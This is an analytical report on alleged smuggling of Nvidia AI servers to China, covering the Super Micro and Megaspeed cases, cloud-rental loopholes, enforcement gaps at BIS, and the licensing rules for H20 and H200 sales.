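The US Department of Justice's announcement of the first charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alleged scheme in some detail.

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for itself.
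2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the final user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
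5. When anyone came to inspect the servers, the group showed them non-working replicas.

Nobody involved had a licence to export the servers to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and the scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). BIS brought the H800 under its controls that month.

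The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Its announcement gives no total for servers sent to China over the whole period, though news reports often describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case. If each chip cost between $25,000 and $50,000 including its share of the server, $510 million would buy roughly 10,000 to 20,000 chips, or 1,300 to 2,600 servers. Prosecutors say the group staged "thousands" of dummy servers, which suggests it had at least that many real ones to account for. But an FBI official quoted in the same announcement mentioned only "hundreds" of diverted servers, so the number diverted is still unclear.

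The AI diffusion rule may have caused the rush in the spring of 2025. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, and the rule would have required a licence for large orders to most of Southeast Asia, so anyone who wanted to use a pass-through company there had good reason to hurry. BIS then dropped the rule, so sellers could still ship large orders to Company-1's country without a licence.

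That country is probably Thailand. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm behind Thailand's national AI effort, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers (published in The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. When Quartz (2026) covered the story in May, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

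### What is alleged, admitted and proved

| Defendant | Alleged part | Status on 9 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liaw, 71, US citizen | Directed orders through front buyers and got compliance holds lifted | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Chang, 53, Taiwanese citizen | Helped to arrange orders, audits and false leases | Fugitive |
| Sun, 44, Taiwanese citizen | Brokered orders and staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; sentencing due in September 2027 |
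| Shao, 52, Chinese citizen | Financed servers and coordinated their shipment to China | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Only Sun has admitted guilt. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sun first pleaded not guilty, then changed the plea as part of a deal with prosecutors. The plea covers four conspiracies: to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The obstruction charge was not among those announced in March.

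The guilty plea makes it very hard to argue that no scheme existed, since one of the alleged organisers has confessed to conspiring with somebody. But it convicts only the person who made it and does not establish what Liaw knew. No jury has yet heard evidence about the leases, the lifted holds or the dollar figures. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can point out that people who make deals with prosecutors have an incentive to help them.

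Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware. The trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported that it moved to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence. Chang and Shao may never face trial unless they travel to a country that will extradite them.

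### Who could have noticed

Super Micro's compliance team noticed that something was wrong and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw, a founder of the company, and his colleague Chang then worked to remove the holds and undermine the audits, and that they kept the team's efforts from having any effect.

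The most basic warning sign is an unfamiliar buyer placing very large orders. But if Company-1 is OBON, checks on ownership and blacklists might have found little. A firm central to a national AI programme has a good reason to buy AI servers, and its Thai address did not trigger a licence requirement at the time. A stronger warning sign was that the seller's own executives were allegedly deciding what the buyer should order, using encrypted messaging apps that the compliance team could not see.

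The size of the orders was harder to explain. At the higher price above, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 35 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Few buildings in Southeast Asia have that much spare power. Someone evidently asked where the servers would go, because prosecutors say Chang helped produce false lease agreements to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity. A lease is weak evidence because the customer supplies it. Confirmation from the landlord by phone, or a copy of the electricity contract obtained from the power company, would have been much harder to fake.

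The logistics firm then repacked the servers from the manufacturer's boxes into plain ones, a step nobody at Super Micro would normally have seen. The firm's staff may not have known the export rules, but they could see that a customer was hiding what it shipped, and any of them could have tipped off BIS.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited Company-1's stock at a rented warehouse. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped manage the auditors' access. But an honest auditor who only counted boxes and read serial numbers could have been fooled too.

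The warehouse itself should have raised a question. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips in the spring would normally want them running by August, because servers in boxes earn nothing. There was also a very cheap test available, because the dummies did not work. An auditor could have picked ten boxes at random and asked to see the machines switched on. (A warehouse might not have a suitable power supply, in which case the auditor could have taken the ten machines somewhere that did.)

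The Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million burst. Before the visit, according to prosecutors, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the officer. The Justice Department calls this an "attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was fooled. A grand jury indicted Sun three months later, so investigators cannot have been fooled for long. Still, the group clearly knew an inspector was coming and had time to prepare.

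### A second buyer, in Japan

The December indictment describes an episode even closer to a pure proxy application. In late February 2025 Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Prosecutors allege that Liaw kept working with Shao to get servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

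If this is true, the compliance process correctly rejected a buyer, and a member of the board responded by finding another buyer to name on the form. Customer checks are designed to catch buyers who lie to the seller, so they offer little protection when a senior person at the seller knows the truth and wants the sale. It would help if only someone outside the sales organisation could lift a hold, and if that person compared new orders with recently rejected ones. They might then have been suspicious of an order for 1,000 servers from a new Japanese customer soon after a hold on a buyer that wanted a similar number.

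The choice of Japan also matters under the current rules, because the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 covers Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore but not Japan. If Company-1 is Thai, the requirement would have meant that a government official reviewed its orders. An order from a Japanese company with no Chinese parent would still have depended on the seller's own checks.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced these charges only on 8 December, and they have not yet been tested in court. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

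### Super Micro and Nvidia respond

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), described the three men as individuals associated with the company. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the company had itself been deceived. The company cut ties with all three, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with an outside law firm and a consultancy. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

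The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior leader until the day prosecutors unsealed the charges. The deception defence is plausible for the compliance team, which was allegedly the target of the false documents and the dummies. It is less plausible for the company as a whole, because the alleged ringleader was a co-founder who had worked with Liang for three decades. Super Micro had also broken export-control rules before (Fortune, 2026). The grand jury subpoena shows that prosecutors were still seeking company records in June, though a subpoena is not an accusation.

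Nvidia has responded that it is too far up the supply chain to see what happens at the bottom. A spokesperson told Reuters in May that the company expected its partners to comply strictly at every level and would keep working with the government. In December, Huang told senators that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The US charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

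Huang's description fits this chain well. Super Micro was Nvidia's customer, Company-1 was Super Micro's, and the Chinese buyers were Company-1's. But Nvidia may have had someone closer to the trade than that suggests. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities indicted nine people who had allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), they included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. Like the New York indictment, the Taiwanese one is not proof, and one manager's alleged conduct does not show what Nvidia knew, but the allegation makes it harder to treat Nvidia's distance from the Chinese buyers as a complete explanation.

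### The other prosecutions

| Case | Date | Value | Alleged or admitted route | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | Charges in March and December 2026 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | US and Taiwan to Southeast Asia, then China | One guilty plea; one trial pending; two fugitives |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Exports from October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million | US to China and Hong Kong | A Texas man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
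| Aperia | Charges in February 2025 | $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, and possibly onward | Singapore charged three men with fraud |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Charges in March 2026 | $170 million | California to China through Thailand | Three people charged |
| Taiwan | Raids and indictments in 2026 | No public total | Taiwan to China, with forged documents | Nine people indicted |
| California exporter | Charges in October 2026 | $300 million | US to China | One man charged |

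Operation Gatekeeper is the only other case in the table with an admission of guilt. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the company Hao Global from the Houston area, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. The court kept the records sealed until December, more than three years after the export controls began. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, described the case as purportedly the first of its kind.

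The $170 million case seems to have begun earlier in the chain. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Adding up the table's third column would give a meaningless total, because it would combine the value of chips that people tried to buy with the value of chips that arrived.

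Singapore and Taiwan had to use their own laws. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls as such, but it can prosecute people who lie to a supplier. Its prosecutors accused the men in the Aperia case of misrepresenting who would use servers from Dell and Super Micro. The Taiwanese case also depends on forged documents. Other governments can help this way without adopting the US rules, but only if somebody has lied in a way that local law punishes. A Malaysian company that openly rented its chips to a Chinese customer might not have broken any local law.

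Two of the routes involve Thailand, and a third involves Singapore and Malaysia. The November 2026 rule now covers all three countries. It is too early to tell whether the rule has closed these routes or moved the business elsewhere.

### How much BIS can check

BIS is small compared with the trade it polices. In 2024, while Company-1 was placing orders, the agency's budget was about $191 million, which covered rule-writing and licensing as well as enforcement. Company-1 bought servers worth about thirteen times that amount. BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency made about a thousand checks on users a year, and these covered other exports as well as chips.

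One officer cannot verify thousands of servers in several countries and would usually have to rely on labels and paperwork. The group that allegedly used a hair dryer to swap labels seems to have understood this. More officers would help, but the ten extra employees expected under the Chip Security Act would mostly do other work.

Conspiring to break export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracies carry up to five years each. BIS can also fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, which would be just over $1 billion for $510 million of servers. But prison terms deter only people who expect to be caught in a country that will extradite them. Two of the four defendants in the Super Micro case are beyond the reach of US authorities, including the only one accused of financing purchases from the Chinese side.

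Enforcement is also slow compared with the useful life of a chip.

| Event in the Super Micro case | Time since mid-May 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Super Micro's August 2025 audit | About 3 months |
| Commerce Department check | About 7 months |
| First indictment | 10 months |
| Sun's guilty plea | Nearly 17 months |
| Charges against Shao | Nearly 19 months |
| Liaw's trial, if it starts on time | About 22 months |

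The first indictment came 29 months after the scheme's alleged start in October 2023. Operation Gatekeeper was faster, with a guilty plea about five months after the last exports and about a year after the first. Ten months is not especially slow for a complicated conspiracy that spans several countries, and investigators may have waited to gather evidence such as the camera footage, but it is still a long time for export control. By March 2027, the servers that went to China in the spring of 2025 will have been available to their buyers for almost two years, and a verdict against Liaw then would not disable them.

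### If the chips had needed a renewal or a location check

Either mechanism would have discredited Company-1's alleged story that the servers were sitting in a warehouse. Dummy servers can't sign a challenge, so a timing check would have produced no response from Southeast Asia, and under the March version of the Chip Security Act Super Micro would have had to report this after a reasonable time. Company-1 could have said that boxed servers don't respond, an excuse that might have worked for a few months but would have been hard to repeat for $2.5 billion of hardware. Operating licences would have caused it a worse problem, because requesting renewals would have shown that the chips were running and not in boxes, while without renewals the chips in China would have stopped. It could have claimed to run a large data centre, with Liaw and Chang vouching for it, and forwarded the licences to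 China. That lie would have required a real building and a real electricity supply, and a location check would have exposed it within days. Neither mechanism would have revealed who was behind the Japanese company's order, and if that company had kept its servers in Japan and let customers in China use them over the internet, it would have passed every check.

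## Megaspeed: chips rented from abroad and chips an audit could not find

Some companies already keep servers outside China and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The best known is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company for which Liaw allegedly found a Japanese buyer. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect it also sent some chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

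### A games company's former subsidiary

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud computing company with ties to state-backed investors. 7Road split it off and renamed it in 2023, about five months after the first US chip controls, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, which the US had banned from export to China.

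Megaspeed looked very small for a buyer of 136,000 chips, which would draw about 95 megawatts before cooling, at 700 watts each. According to Tom's Hardware, reporters who visited in 2025 found two employees in Singapore who did not know what their company did, and a tiny Malaysian shopfront with no engineers. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a cloud company can pay data-centre operators to run its machines. Still, it should have prompted questions. Nvidia instead made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a public mark of approval.

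Accounts of who owns Megaspeed conflict. According to Crypto News Navigator, an Nvidia spokesperson said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Tom's Hardware reported that records linked Megaspeed's ownership to shell firms run from Shanghai. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched corporate records and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

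It is unclear who ran Megaspeed. Its filings listed Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) as managing director for only the first eight months. Farrell (2026) reported in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that prosecutors allege an executive whose career matches Alice Huang's kept a leadership role after stepping down in November 2023. If so, a compliance officer who checked the names of Megaspeed's directors in 2024 would have missed someone who was helping to run it.

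Alibaba, a Megaspeed customer, also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Grunewald remarks that this looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips, but a lender is not legally an owner, and US export law treats the two very differently.

### The missing 50,000

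BIS inspected a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 and reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. Nvidia's own suspicions began with boxed servers. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some during a site visit, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not ship to.

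In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It located about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. In November 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses.

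The chips may well have been there all along. Data centres often open late, and a company that expects a shortage may order its chips early. But at Megaspeed's average price, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion. If a chip is useful for five years, leaving that many in boxes for six months wastes about $170 million, which is a lot for a company that was borrowing from its main customer.

Switching on a random sample of 60 chips and challenging each one would be cheap and a much better test than counting boxes, which could contain dummies, as alleged in the Super Micro case. An outside inspector should choose the sample, because Nvidia has an interest in the result.

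Other evidence of smuggling comes mostly from unnamed people. People familiar with a related Chinese company told The Information, a technology news site, that Megaspeed either rented its chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers or shipped them into China. Two people who know Alice Huang told the site that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many were Megaspeed's. If Nvidia did see 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips outside China, at most 50,000 of the known imports could be among the 240,000, so at least 190,000 would have come from other buyers.

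The first official accusation came in the indictment of 8 December 2026, in which the US Department of Justice alleged that the defendants had diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying that some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant.

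The indictment does not explain what happened to the missing 50,000 chips. If Shao's companies or the Japanese firm placed orders on Megaspeed's behalf, those servers might never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records. Nvidia could then have found every chip on its list without finding the ones in those servers. The order through Japan alone was for more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,000 chips if each server held eight.

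### Nvidia's lawyer and the Commerce Department

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), issued on 17 November, describes the government's investigation. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That same month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, identified in the statement as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

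The two departments left out an episode that the press reported. After the authorities in Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening, according to Grunewald. The New York Times reported that Commerce then halted its inquiry, as Stanciuc (2026) recounted in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*.

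The order of events does not show that the call caused the handover. Regulators often hand a case to prosecutors when it becomes criminal, and a supplier might reasonably ask about a large customer whose executive was in custody. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating for over a year, which suggests the case was not dropped. But BIS relies on Nvidia for information about buyers, and it is awkward for a company that supplies evidence to contact the investigators about the suspect's case. Congress could clear up much of this by obtaining the records of the call and of the decision to hand over the case.

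Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. This matters to the sales because the seller's own checks were usually the only ones on a Singapore buyer with no declared Chinese parent, and employees may hesitate to ask hard questions if their chief executive is close to an executive at the buyer. Nvidia opened an internal investigation on 8 November 2026. Oreskovic reported from the hearing that Teter blocked sales to Megaspeed while the relationship was still going on, which counts in Nvidia's favour. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

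### From "no evidence" to "regretfully"

Nvidia's public statements about smuggling changed a great deal in eighteen months.

| Date | Public statement | Events around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Jensen Huang sees no evidence that anyone is diverting AI chips to China | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed |
| December 2025 | A spokesperson reports no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed | Nvidia has already stopped selling to Megaspeed, and audits it late in the year |
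| November 2026 | Jensen Huang says Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips | Nvidia has visited more warehouses |
| 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang tells senators that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips | US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025 |

Jensen Huang's May 2025 remark may have been honest. He testified that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, and the request for records could have arrived after he spoke. The remark was still surprising, because three months earlier Singapore had charged three men in a case involving $390 million of servers.

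The December 2025 statement is harder to defend. A customer's refusal to open its boxes is some evidence of diversion, even if there may be an innocent explanation. Nvidia may have meant that it had no proof, but a reader would have understood something stronger. In a June 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Teter and the head of Nvidia's audit committee about the accuracy of the company's public statements on diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the December hearing that Jensen Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

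Jensen Huang admitted in his testimony that smuggling happens, which indictments and a guilty plea had already made hard to deny. He did not say that Megaspeed had done it, so the testimony established less about the company than the headlines implied.

### When a Chinese company may rent a chip

Export law developed around goods that cross borders. When a company in Hangzhou rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays in Malaysia. BIS applied this logic to cloud computing in 2009, when it advised that a company providing computing power is not the exporter of the data a customer produces with it. In 2014 it advised that letting a customer use software in the cloud without downloading it does not export the software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the "cloud loophole" to this history.

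So the legality of Megaspeed's main business depended on who owned the chips. The licence requirement in force since 17 November 2023 covers Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but not customers who rent chips from a buyer. The table shows how this applied to a large data centre, and what BIS changed in November 2026.

| Owner of the chips | Main user | Location | Licence to export the chips before November 2026? | Now? |
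| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Malaysian firms | Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Alibaba | Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Singapore company with no Chinese parent | Alibaba | Japan | No | Yes, if the seller knows and Chinese use exceeds about 760 H100s |
| Alibaba subsidiary | Alibaba | Anywhere outside the United States | Yes | Yes |

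Alibaba could do the same work in every data centre it used, but until November 2026 only the arrangement in the last row required a licence. This is why the dispute over Megaspeed's ownership matters. If Megaspeed's real headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, nearly every shipment after mid-November 2023 needed a licence. If not, it could lawfully buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba.

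The public evidence does not settle whether Megaspeed meets BIS's test, which refers to headquarters and parent companies. A loan from Alibaba would not be enough to meet it, and a director's home in Shanghai would not necessarily be enough either. But when most of a company's directors live in China and its Singapore office has two employees, investigators have good reason to ask where its headquarters really is.

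Nvidia regards rental to Chinese companies as a way to maintain American leadership in AI, according to Thairath Online. The argument has some merit, because rented chips stay in countries where US officials can visit them and their owner can end a customer's access, while nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. But a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips and copies it home still has the model after the lease ends.

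### The year of the subsidiary gap

For about a year, a Chinese company may have been able to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary instead of renting them from a company like Megaspeed. The AI diffusion rule had moved the 2023 requirement on foreign subsidiaries into a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, exporters could not easily tell whether the older requirement still applied. A seller with a large order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had an incentive to decide that it did not.

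On 31 May 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied throughout because it predated the diffusion rule. A spokesperson said BIS was only clarifying a requirement in place since 2023, Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz.

Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips this way. If that is right, the gap let through more chips than Megaspeed ever imported. The same article suggests that the gap might help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, though a boom in ordinary data-centre construction could also have contributed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number exported was unclear. "Hundreds of thousands" is therefore best treated as an informed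 allegation until someone publishes sales records.

If, as BIS says, the requirement never lapsed, anyone who sold to these subsidiaries without a licence or an exception broke the law. But BIS also wrote that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could go on using and servicing their chips until further notice. This was probably fair to companies that had relied on a confusing announcement. It also meant that any chips that got through because BIS had left its rule in doubt could stay in use. Buyers did not have to deceive an inspector or set up a front company to get them.

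### The Remote Access Security Act

The November 2026 rule restricts rental only by regulating chip sales, so it seems to do little about chips a cloud company already owns, such as the 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the U.S. House passed it, would let BIS regulate the rental itself. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS could require licences for remote access, as it does for exports, and penalise companies that provided it without a required licence.

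The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A cloud company that avoids asking who its customers are may be negligent even if it knows nothing. The bill does not lower the standard of proof for a person's state of mind in criminal cases, so carelessness would probably lead to fines rather than prison.

The bill would not ban anything by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which chips and customers to cover. BIS would also have to keep two congressional committees informed. The Senate's version is narrower in that it specifically mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. A rule limited to such uses would be difficult to enforce, since a company renting out chips can measure how much computing a customer uses much more easily than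 it can tell what the resulting model will be able to do.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current one went to the Senate Banking Committee and is still there, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The annual defence bill has its own remote-access requirement and may now be a faster route.

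A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such reporting might help an honest company that suspects its customer is a front. It would have made no difference to Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba, because Megaspeed knew who its customer was and was generally free to serve it.

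### An owner with nothing to hide

Unlike most of the evasion described so far, renting chips to Alibaba did not require anyone to lie about where a chip was or who would use it. Suppose Megaspeed had kept all its chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and each chip had needed a monthly operating licence and a daily location check. Megaspeed could have written "Alibaba" on every renewal form, and the authority would have had no legal ground to refuse. Every chip would also have passed its location checks.

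A great deal of computing can pass through this route. If Megaspeed had rented the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found to one customer for 90 days, and the customer had achieved 40% of an H100's peak speed on each, the total would be

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds × 86,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is nearly three times the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, and the figure understates the power of the Blackwell chips. The chips were in several data centres, so using all of them for a single training run would have been difficult. Grunewald estimates that remotely accessed and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

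Operating licences would become more useful once the law restricted rental. An export licence is a decision about a sale, so a stricter rule comes too late for chips already shipped. Monthly renewals of an operating licence would have let the authority apply a new limit on rental to the chips Megaspeed already had. Honest cloud companies would have reason to dislike this power, since a contract that was legal when they signed it could become impossible to fulfil within weeks.

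Alibaba had no reason to hide that it was a tenant while renting was legal, but a tenant facing a ban could rent through a front company. Checking where internet traffic goes would not reliably expose such a tenant, because customers can carry their data by hand. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of people taking suitcases full of storage drives to rented servers.

The November rule's threshold is about 760 H100s, so a Chinese company that wanted the equivalent of 86,000 H100s without exceeding it would have to spread its work over at least 113 data centres. That would be useless for a large training run that needs its chips close together. Using front companies to hide its identity in one large data centre would be much easier.

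## Licensed sales to China and buyers who hid their identity

A Chinese company can buy AI chips directly, without a front company or a rented server in Malaysia, if the US government licenses the sale. The Trump administration has allowed such sales twice, first of Nvidia's H20 chip and then of the much faster H200. Both times the Chinese government held back most of the purchases.

### The H20

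Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 limits. One tier of those limits began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, and the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of an H100's. But the limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 exchanges data with its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. When a language model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was good for running models despite being weak for training them.

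In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory, as Saleem recounted on the technology site Wccftech. In July the administration relented. The chairman of the House committee on China promised to seek an explanation, while the White House's AI adviser defended the change. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

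By then Beijing had become the obstacle to sales. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, or roughly 4,000 chips at $12,000 each.

### The conditions on an H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule five weeks later (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

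News reports had linked Trump's decision to Huawei's progress with its own AI chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Huawei's newest system beat Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips. The committee argued that a country's total computing power matters most, and that China remained far behind on that measure. If that is right, several hundred thousand H200s would give China more of the computing power it lacks.

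An exporter who wants BIS to consider an H200 sale on its merits has to meet these conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 fits easily. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just fits, and Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of a model's exports to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
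- **American supply.** The sale must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- **The buyer.** The chips must not be for a military user or a blacklisted company, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers.
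- **Remote users.** The exporter must list any cloud customers from China and six other countries. A cloud company must not pass models trained on the chips to customers missing from the application unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap is looser than it sounds because it is based on all US sales since the model's launch. If Nvidia has sold 1.2 million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 600,000 to China, even if those customers now buy newer chips.

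The government's 25% share of the price isn't in the rule. The government collects it as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The rule's testing requirement ensures that the chips pass through the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the government taxes the import instead.

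The rule is oddly stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. BIS will consider licensing H200 sales to Alibaba in Hangzhou, but still refuses by default if Alibaba wants the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them much more easily.

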